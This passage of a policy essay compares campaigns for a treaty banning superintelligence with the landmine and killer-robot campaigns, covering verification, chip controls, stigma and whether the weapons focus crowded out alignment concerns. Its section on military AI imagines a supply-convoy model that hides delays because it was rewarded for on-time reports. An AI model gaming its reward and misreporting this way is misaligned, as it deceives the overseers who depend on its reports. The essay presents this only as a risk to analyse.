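| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Possibly only a "coalition of the willing" | The ban treaty for getting started, the IAEA for enforcement |
| Future of Life Institute statement | Not specified | Neither, since it describes no treaty |
| PauseAI | The United States and China | The IAEA |
| ControlAI | One country, which passes a law and then negotiates | Inspection, as in "trust but verify" |

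The red lines call uses both models, which is reasonable if a small group of countries drafts the rules and the others join later. But the landmine and nuclear bans show that such a group can finish a treaty, not that its inspectors would get into a data centre in California or Beijing.

PauseAI has a similar difficulty. It wants a treaty process that no single country can veto, a need that landmine campaigners discovered in Geneva. But it also calls the involvement of both the United States and China "crucial". If a treaty is no use without China, then China can in effect veto it under any rules of procedure.

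The most detailed draft treaties rely on inspection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, has published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades", until people know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement, limit the computing power used for training, and verify where the chips are. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nuclear arms control needed several agreements over decades: one to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and START, which cut American and Soviet arsenals.

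START is probably a better comparison than the IAEA. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that don't have nuclear weapons, whereas an agency for AI would have to inspect the countries that lead in AI. Under START, the two leading nuclear powers let each other's inspectors into their bases. But they had thousands of missiles to spare, and neither thought that one more might give either side a decisive advantage.

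The Chemical Weapons Convention may be an even closer parallel, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on it. The convention bans a whole class of weapon for every member, and OPCW inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well, because many of the ingredients have civilian uses. The red lines organisers credit the convention with the destruction of all declared stockpiles, over 72,000 tonnes. Most of that belonged to the United States and Russia, which had agreed to give it up.

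### How superintelligence differs from landmines

Landmine campaigners began with people whom mines had injured. Superintelligence has not hurt anyone, and if the campaigners against it are right, waiting for the first victims could mean acting too late. They rely instead on warnings from experts, including the heads of companies developing AI. ControlAI quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on the danger of extinction. The landmine campaign never had comparable support from mine manufacturers. But a company's warning is easy to dismiss as marketing when the company keeps developing the technology.

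The LessWrong post *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* makes the point about victims by comparing superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Anyone can explain the danger of nuclear weapons in one sentence: an explosion destroys a city. The danger of superintelligence is abstract, hard to demonstrate in advance and easy to caricature as science fiction. Campaigners against killer robots faced the same problem in 2012, even though killer robots were much easier to picture.

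Superintelligence is also harder to define than a mine. The Future of Life Institute describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but its press release says "most" tasks, and MIRI's draft says "all". Under a definition that requires "all", a system that could take over a country's power grid but could not outperform humans at writing poetry would be legal. Developers also cannot always know what a model will be able to do before they train it.

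PauseAI's numerical limits are much easier to apply, but they only cover a model's size and test scores. Many models already on sale would exceed them, and a better training method could produce a more dangerous system that stays below them. This problem is worse than the one with autonomous weapons, where governments at least argue about what a machine does once activated.

Landmines were also easy to give up, since armies gained little from them and few companies depended on them. Advanced AI has great military value and even greater commercial value. As noted in the LessWrong post, companies were not selling nuclear weapons for profit during the Cold War, whereas an AI treaty would restrict something people use for programming, drug discovery and mathematics.

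PauseAI replies that it is not trying to take away products people already use, and that no workers would lose their jobs. That is a good answer for superintelligence in the strict sense, which nobody sells, but a much weaker one for a limit near the level of GPT-4, because companies have since sold many better models and their investors are funding the next ones.

AI campaigners have fewer producers to stop than landmine campaigners did. Dozens of countries had made mines, which need little more than explosive, a casing and a fuse. Only a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, can train the most advanced AI. In principle, the American and Chinese governments could stop nearly all of them, though these two governments are the least used to giving in to campaigners.

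The landmine treaty can work despite weak verification. Governments report on their own stockpiles, and the campaign's researchers publish what they find. If a member secretly keeps a few thousand mines, the treaty still prevents most of the harm it was meant to prevent. A superintelligence treaty would need stricter verification, because one hidden project might be enough to build a superintelligence.

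### When one developer stays outside

The landmine treaty has protected people even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. If ten countries each lay 1,000 mines a year and six of them stop, 6,000 fewer mines go into the ground every year. People who live where those mines would have been laid are safer, whatever the other four countries do.

The case for a ban on superintelligence is different. A speaker presenting a treaty proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* argued that the treaty must cover the whole world because superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Stopping its own companies would not protect a country if superintelligence were developed elsewhere.

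Suppose, for illustration, that two leading developers each have a 30 per cent chance of building an uncontrollable superintelligence within ten years, and eight followers have a 1 per cent chance each. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the ten does it is 1 − 0.7² × 0.99⁸, or about 55 per cent. If only the eight followers sign a treaty and keep to it, the probability falls only to 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. If only the two leaders do, it falls to 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 per cent.

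So a treaty joined by eight of the ten developers would achieve almost nothing, while one joined by only two could achieve a great deal. The landmine treaty was nearly the opposite, and its campaigners could sensibly count signatures. By the same reasoning, if Congress passed the Sanders bill, it would matter more than a declaration by a hundred governments without AI companies, even with at most one country behind it.

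The figure would not stay at 8 per cent, however, because followers catch up when leaders stop, and MIRI's draft imagines a halt that could last decades. PauseAI argues that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough to begin with because China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind". That is out of date, since the best Chinese models are now only months behind. A few months would still help if researchers could use them to make AI safer, but they are unlikely to be enough alone.

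The case for a ban assumes that a superintelligence built with present methods would be uncontrollable. If careful developers could control one and careless developers could not, a ban that only the careful ones obeyed might make things worse. Landmines did not raise this problem, because a responsible army that gave up its mines did not make the remaining ones more dangerous.

### Chips, supply chains and stigma

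The campaigners' main reply is that countries could stop an outsider without its consent. Training the most advanced AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. PauseAI names ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips; TSMC, which manufactures the chips; and Nvidia, which designs them. Governments could track the chips much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. PauseAI also suggests inspecting data centres, monitoring electricity use and rewarding whistleblowers. Under MIRI's treaty, countries that refused to join would get no chips.

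No group of countries could have cut off the supply of landmines in this way. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so two of the three companies are outside the United States and China. A coalition of middle-sized countries might have more power over AI than it ever had over weapons. But Taiwan and the Netherlands both rely on the United States for their defence, so neither is likely to use that power against American companies.

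In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Deakin University researcher Muhammad Amir accepts nuclear arms control as a model for red lines and crisis communication, but not for enforcement. A weapons programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people all over the world. China's SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year of the United States restricting chip exports.

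Amir is right that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor, and that knowledge of how to build one will spread. But the largest training runs need visible facilities that are full of chips and use as much electricity as a town. His example shows that China could make some advanced chips, but not that it could make enough to keep up. Chip controls look like a decent way to delay a determined country, though they seem unlikely to stop it for decades.

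Amir also mentions that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. He takes this as evidence that a halt achieves little, because the vulnerability that worried officials also existed in rival systems. The episode also shows that a government can quickly stop one of the world's leading AI products when it wants to.

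Others question whether the US and Chinese governments would ever want a ban. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say?* answers that nobody knows what either would accept until they negotiate, since a government may agree to something it dislikes in return for concessions. This is a fair point, but it gives no reason to expect agreement, and both governments currently treat AI as a competition to win.

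Stigma might work better on companies than on governments. PauseAI protests outside AI companies because a bad reputation can affect their customers, investors, staff morale and recruitment. Google's employees showed in 2018 that this can work, and senior people at the leading companies have already signed the red lines call, although their chief executives have not. But stigma would have to work on every leading company at once, because an engineer who leaves one in protest slows it relative to its rivals, which may care less.

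One of PauseAI's examples of stigma is human cloning. The 2005 UN declaration on cloning is not binding, yet about 60 countries have banned the practice fully or partly, and PauseAI says there has been no verified case of a cloned human. These bans seem to have held without inspectors or negotiations between great powers. However, cloning people never offered much profit or military advantage, and a single secret clone would not have endangered anyone else.

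Campaigners who rely on chip controls also have less time than the landmine campaign, which relied on stigma. PauseAI expects the cost of training to keep falling until someone can train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on an ordinary computer. At that point, tracking specialised chips would no longer help. PauseAI therefore suggests considering limits on publishing better training methods and ways to slow improvements in computer hardware. These measures would restrict scientific research and the whole computer industry, which is far more than any weapons ban has required governments to enforce.

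## Whether the focus on weapons helped or crowded out concern about alignment

The campaigns against superintelligence began about ten years after the campaign against killer robots. In between, diplomats working on dangerous AI dealt mainly with weapons. That focus may have helped people who worried about alignment by getting governments used to the idea that AI might need international rules. It may also have hurt them by suggesting that weapons were the only dangerous kind of AI.

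The focus on weapons crowded out concern about alignment only if it took something, such as news coverage, money or a government's time, that alignment would otherwise have had. If a newspaper ran ten articles on killer robots in 2016 and none on alignment, that alone would not show crowding out, because its editor may have chosen between the two or may never have heard of alignment.

### News coverage before ChatGPT

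Crowding out is most plausible between 2013 and 2022. The weapons campaign had a memorable name and regular UN meetings that gave reporters a reason to write, while alignment researchers had neither. Carpenter found that calling the weapons "killer robots" did not change how many people supported a ban, but did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign. At its launch, the campaign had also told people not to think about machines with a will of their own.

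The best evidence on those years comes from Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers then marked the hopes and fears in each paragraph. Loss of control and military uses were separate categories.

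The share of articles about AI that expressed fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz list this fear, along with ethics and jobs, among the worries that had grown in recent years, but they do not list military uses. They also trained software to recognise the same fear in Reddit posts and found a similar trend there between 2010 and 2015.

So attention to loss of control was growing in the same years that the weapons campaign was starting. It might have grown more without the campaign, but it was clearly not disappearing. However, the workers marked loss of control only 231 times in thirty years of articles, and a single worker's vote was enough to count. The articles also stop in 2016, when the campaign was three years old and *Slaughterbots* had not yet come out.

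The newspaper did not always treat the two fears as competing, and a 2009 article presented war as one example of a wider problem. It reported that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control over systems doing everything "from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone".

### News coverage after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared coverage on 18 popular news sites in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The number of articles collected rose from 132 to 842 a month. The share that used the language of danger, which included words about weapons and crime, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

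To find out why, two of the researchers' annotators each read 400 sentences that used such language. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds of those from afterwards. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change mainly to fraud and abuse, and to warnings about unspecified "AI risks". They don't mention weapons as a cause. Some of the unspecific warnings were presumably about losing control of AI, but it is impossible to tell how many.

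Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) come closer to a direct comparison in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that included the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Their search terms included "autonomous weapon" and "weapons system", so they were unlikely to miss coverage of weapons. Two of them sorted 1,060 statements about AI's harms by hand, putting 38 under existential risk, which includes misalignment, and 12 under violence and extremism, which includes the use of AI in warfare.

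If weapons had been crowding alignment out of the news, we would expect those numbers to be reversed. But the categories overlap. Some of the existential items concerned a loss of control that leads to war, and some military items may have been classed as misuse.

Allaham and colleagues also used an AI model to classify the harms in all 16,312 articles, and it identified existential risk in about 7 per cent of them. That figure is probably a little high, because in a test about a quarter of the items the model labelled existential belonged in other categories. The researchers' instructions defined existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone had pasted in the wrong text, though the model's labels mostly fit the intended meaning.

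*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, used broader categories. It found that 20 per cent of American articles on AI's harms dealt with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, compared with 37 per cent for economic and environmental harm and 31 per cent for malicious use. The safety category ranges from chatbots' weak safeguards, which left-leaning outlets tended to write about, to the end of humanity, which right-leaning outlets preferred. Articles about alignment must therefore make up well below 20 per cent of the total.

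By then, jobs, fraud and elections were more likely than weapons to have crowded alignment out of the news. Much coverage of AI was not about danger. *Contending Frames*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that many articles are plain financial reporting. A review of 30 studies, described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant.

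When total coverage is growing this fast, a subject can also lose share while getting more articles. Monthly coverage rose more than sixfold after ChatGPT, as editors added stories about AI much faster than they replaced one with another. A subject whose share fell by half would still have had about three times as many articles as before.

### The *Terminator* problem

The two causes share images, mostly from the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer called Skynet turns on humanity. The films are therefore about both autonomous weapons and loss of control. Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet as an example of loss of control and "killer drones" as an example of military use, but a reader who remembers the films might not separate the two concerns.

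Campaigners against autonomous weapons used science fiction imagery to get attention, but it also exposed them to criticism. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, who studied science fiction's influence on the debate, describe on the politics site Good Authority how news outlets illustrated stories about a treaty with pictures from science fiction films, while supporters of the weapons accused campaigners of scaremongering. *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (AIhub, 2024) argues that many pictures of military AI still misrepresent what the debate is about.

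People worried about alignment have met the same reaction. According to Stuff, a South African technology magazine, the British technology minister Paul Scully warned in 2023 that talking only about "some rogue, Terminator-style scenario" would make people miss the good that AI could do. In a single sentence, the Reuters Institute article criticizes both "sensationalist coverage focused on killer robots" and wild claims about existential risk.

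Ten years of killer robot headlines may have made it easier to laugh at the later warnings, though Scully could have made the joke without those headlines. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, and Carpenter argues that the campaigners drew on a fear people already had instead of creating it.

The academics and other experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had almost the opposite complaint, that stories about superintelligence were so entertaining they might distract people from more pressing problems. One of them said the books by Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom contained wonderful stories, which made superintelligence easy to talk about but did not make it the greatest risk. On this view, other issues were not keeping alignment from getting attention.

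### Politicians' attention

Governments were still interested in dangerous AI after ten years of talks about killer robots, and concern about existential risk reached politicians quickly once it had prominent backers. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The philosopher Huw Price writes in *Big bang, low bar* that the question was soon being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

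It is harder to tell whether the talks created any of that interest. The scientists' statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention autonomous weapons. Some of its signatories, including Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, had also signed the letters against killer robots, so they already had some experience with public warnings about AI. But by 2023 politicians could try ChatGPT, which probably did more to persuade them than any earlier campaign.

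The two sets of campaigners now mostly approach different politicians. In 2025, 41 members of parliament from eight countries, including Brazil, Germany, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, signed a pledge of support for Stop Killer Robots. Britain, where ControlAI collected politicians' signatures for its own statement, was not among the eight. A politician can easily sign both pledges. Legislative time is more limited, but a weapons treaty under negotiation in Geneva takes up very little of it.

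### Separate rules for military and civilian AI

Most of the new rules on AI don't apply to armed forces. If campaigners had caused this exemption by treating military AI as a separate problem with its own treaty, it would be their largest effect on alignment, because the same model can run in a hospital and in a command centre.

| Rules or body | What they leave out | Older basis for leaving it out |
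|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | National defence; governments may also exempt activities that protect national security | The organisation's founding statute of 1949, which excludes national defence |
| UN scientific panel on AI (2025) | The military domain | No formal bar, but the UN has long handled disarmament in a separate committee |

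It is hard to blame the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for the exemption of military AI from European rules, because European institutions excluded defence long before the campaign existed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, excluded national defence from its remit when it was founded, sixty-four years before the campaign. The EU's 1995 directive on data protection also exempted defence and state security. Governments that did not want the EU to regulate military databases were not going to accept EU regulation of military AI.

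However, the Geneva talks that campaigners had asked for made the AI Act's military exemption easier to justify. The Act's preamble defends the exemption partly on the ground that international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. With diplomats discussing that subject, a lawmaker uneasy about the exemption could tell herself that somebody else was dealing with the problem.

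Campaigners could have had the most influence over the UN panel, because no founding document constrained the governments. But in March 2024 the General Assembly had already limited its first resolution on safe AI, led by the United States, to the non-military domain. Military powers would have had reasons to keep a scientific panel away from their weapons even without a campaign.

The division has probably helped alignment in one respect. The AI Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most capable models. This put alignment in a binding law, though only in the preamble, while the weapons talks had not yet reached negotiations. France or Poland might have fought much harder over the Act if it had covered their weapons. As Anthony Aguirre pointed out about the OECD, leaving out the military makes agreement easier.

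The focus on weapons has also left a gap around military AI that is not used as a weapon. Armies are under more pressure than most employers to let machines act without waiting for people, so a military system that pursues the wrong goal could do a great deal of damage. Suppose a defence ministry adapts a commercial model to coordinate supply convoys, and the model learns to hide delays because its trainers rewarded it for reporting on-time deliveries. The civilian law does not cover the ministry's use of the model, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it either, because the system does not attack anyone.

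Stop Killer Robots now wants to "break down silos" between civilian and military AI. It is thinking of personal data ending up in targeting systems, not models that deceive their users, but the supply convoy would fall into the same gap between civilian and military rules.

### Money and staff

Stop Killer Robots is a small organisation. Its accounts as an independent body begin in August 2025, and by the end of December it had spent less than half of its income of 1.2 million Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 million). It spent about 106,000 francs on staff, which at Geneva salaries would pay for two or three people full time over those five months, and slightly more on media and communications.

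By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants for AI safety research came to about $7 million in 2015, when the field was much smaller than it is now. The comparison is rough, because five months of the campaign's income may not be typical and organisations such as Human Rights Watch pay their own staff to work on it. But even if all the campaign's money had gone to alignment research instead, it would not have changed that field much.

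The money would also probably not have gone to alignment research, because a donor who cares about landmines and civilian casualties is more likely to support another humanitarian cause. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen warn that competition between NGOs can divert attention from other causes, but they are writing about disarmament, where the same few organisations were already running several campaigns at once.

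It is harder to establish whether the two causes share donors. Most of the campaign's money in that period came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, an umbrella organisation that manages funds for others, and the accounts don't list the original donors. Some of them may also give to AI safety.

In the one case where the money is easy to trace, it went from an AI safety organization to work on weapons. The Future of Life Institute paid for Heather Roff's work on meaningful human control and later for *Slaughterbots*, a film about drones. This left the institute less time for alignment, which is why some effective altruists objected.

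People cannot move between causes as easily as money can. Mary Wareham and Richard Moyes had spent their careers on mines and cluster bombs, and nothing suggests that they would otherwise have worked on alignment. Stuart Russell faced more of a trade-off, since meeting diplomats took time away from his own field. But in 2019, two years after *Slaughterbots*, he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers about the problem of controlling AI. His work against killer robots had presumably made his name familiar to more of those readers.

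### Whether one fear pushes out another

Worrying about one AI risk may leave people less concerned about others. Since 2023, critics of the extinction warnings have often argued that talk of doomsday distracts the public from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

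The three experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the style would be the same across topics. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

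The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms.

One result went the other way in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four should look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the difference was small and in the opposite direction. Chance is the most likely explanation, though the words "do not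 distract" in the paper's title are slightly stronger than these mixed results support.

The experiments tested whether headlines about extinction made people care less about harms like bias and lost jobs, not whether killer robots distract people from alignment. Still, their general finding that hearing about one danger of AI doesn't automatically make people care less about another should count against the idea that fear of killer robots left the public less worried about alignment. But killer robots and runaway superintelligence are both dramatic and sound like films, so they may compete with each other for attention more than either competes with biased hiring software.

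Someone answering a survey can rate every danger highly, but a minister with time for only one bill this year has to choose. The participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, whereas the weapons campaign has lasted thirteen years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open the questions about agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

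The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments in arguing that one should generally assume claims of distraction are false. Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

The participants considered existential risks less likely than immediate ones but thought both would matter about equally if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. The public's sense that extinction is unlikely therefore seems to limit its concern about alignment more than the focus on weapons does.

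Advocates have reached a similar conclusion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the harms were close to home, such as losing a job, damaged relationships or poor mental health. They think warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. This suggests that a nearer danger could lead people towards the more distant one. But autonomous weapons are not close to home for most people in rich countries either, and fear of losing a job may do more to interest people in AI than watching *Slaughterbots*.

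### The case for an alliance

Some scholars have long thought the quarrel over distraction is a waste of time. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that it was a mistake to split the debate into near-term and long-term camps, because the two had more in common than either admitted. A technique that explains why a model rejected a loan application might also help researchers tell whether a more capable model is deceiving them. The rules governments adopt now will also shape what they can do later.

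In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made the more practical suggestion that the two camps could work together on particular policies and leave their deeper disagreement alone. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for cases where people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, two judges may agree that a contract is void without agreeing on a theory of contracts.

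*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) tries to connect the camps differently, arguing that ordinary AI could make other existential dangers worse long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Autonomous weapons fit this argument well if they make a war between nuclear powers more likely. Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the links between them, and worries that too much specialisation makes risk management inefficient.

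Critics reply that the camps are not equally deserving. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Price quotes, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks. Some critics add that talk of future catastrophe helps technology companies by drawing attention away from what their products do today. If so, an alliance would use the credibility of documented harms to support a cause that helps the companies responsible for them.

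This worry has less force for weapons than for, say, biased software. Companies that sell AI to armed forces gain nothing from an alliance that wants to ban some of their products. The extinction warnings have also led to bills that would stop those companies from building what they most want to build.

The campaign against killer robots is a fairly good test of what Stix and Maas later proposed. Human Rights Watch feared for civilians and many AI researchers feared an arms race, but they could call for much the same ban, and both gained from working together.

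People who agree on a policy but not on the reasons for it tend to avoid subjects that might start an argument, and in this case they avoided loss of control. Their agreement might also break down if the technology changed. If engineers built an autonomous weapon that provably did only what its commander intended, someone who cared only about alignment would have little reason to object, but someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to choose whom to kill would object as much as before.

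The alliance therefore gave alignment advocates a useful introduction but little argument for their own cause. A diplomat could have attended every meeting on autonomous weapons since 2014 and become convinced that people must stay in control of weapons, without hearing why a well-meaning company might lose control of an AI system it had built.

### What evidence would settle it

None of this evidence can show what would have happened without the weapons campaign. In the same years, AI became far more capable, famous people began to warn about it, and wars broke out. Any of these could have changed how much attention alignment received.

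The ideal test would compare how alignment's share of AI news changed after the campaign arrived in some countries with how it changed over the same period in similar countries where the campaign was not active. Suppose the share rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first group and from 2 to 7 per cent in the second. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the campaign might have reduced alignment's share by two percentage points. But it would be hard to find a group of countries the campaign had not reached, because it has members in 76 countries and news crosses borders.

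Sudden events are easier to study. Researchers could count articles about alignment in the weeks before and after the release of *Slaughterbots* in November 2017, and compare the change with that expected from the general growth in AI coverage. Fewer articles than expected would suggest that the film drew coverage away from alignment, and more would suggest that it led reporters to the wider subject. Researchers could do the same with legislators' speeches before and after the UN meetings.

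To find out whether the focus on weapons affected funding for alignment, someone would have to ask donors what else they had considered funding. Researchers could test the effect on public opinion by repeating Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with different headlines. One group would read about killer robots, another about AI systems that deceive their developers, and a third about something unrelated. Each participant would then divide a fixed research budget among several dangers, so giving more to one would leave less for the others.
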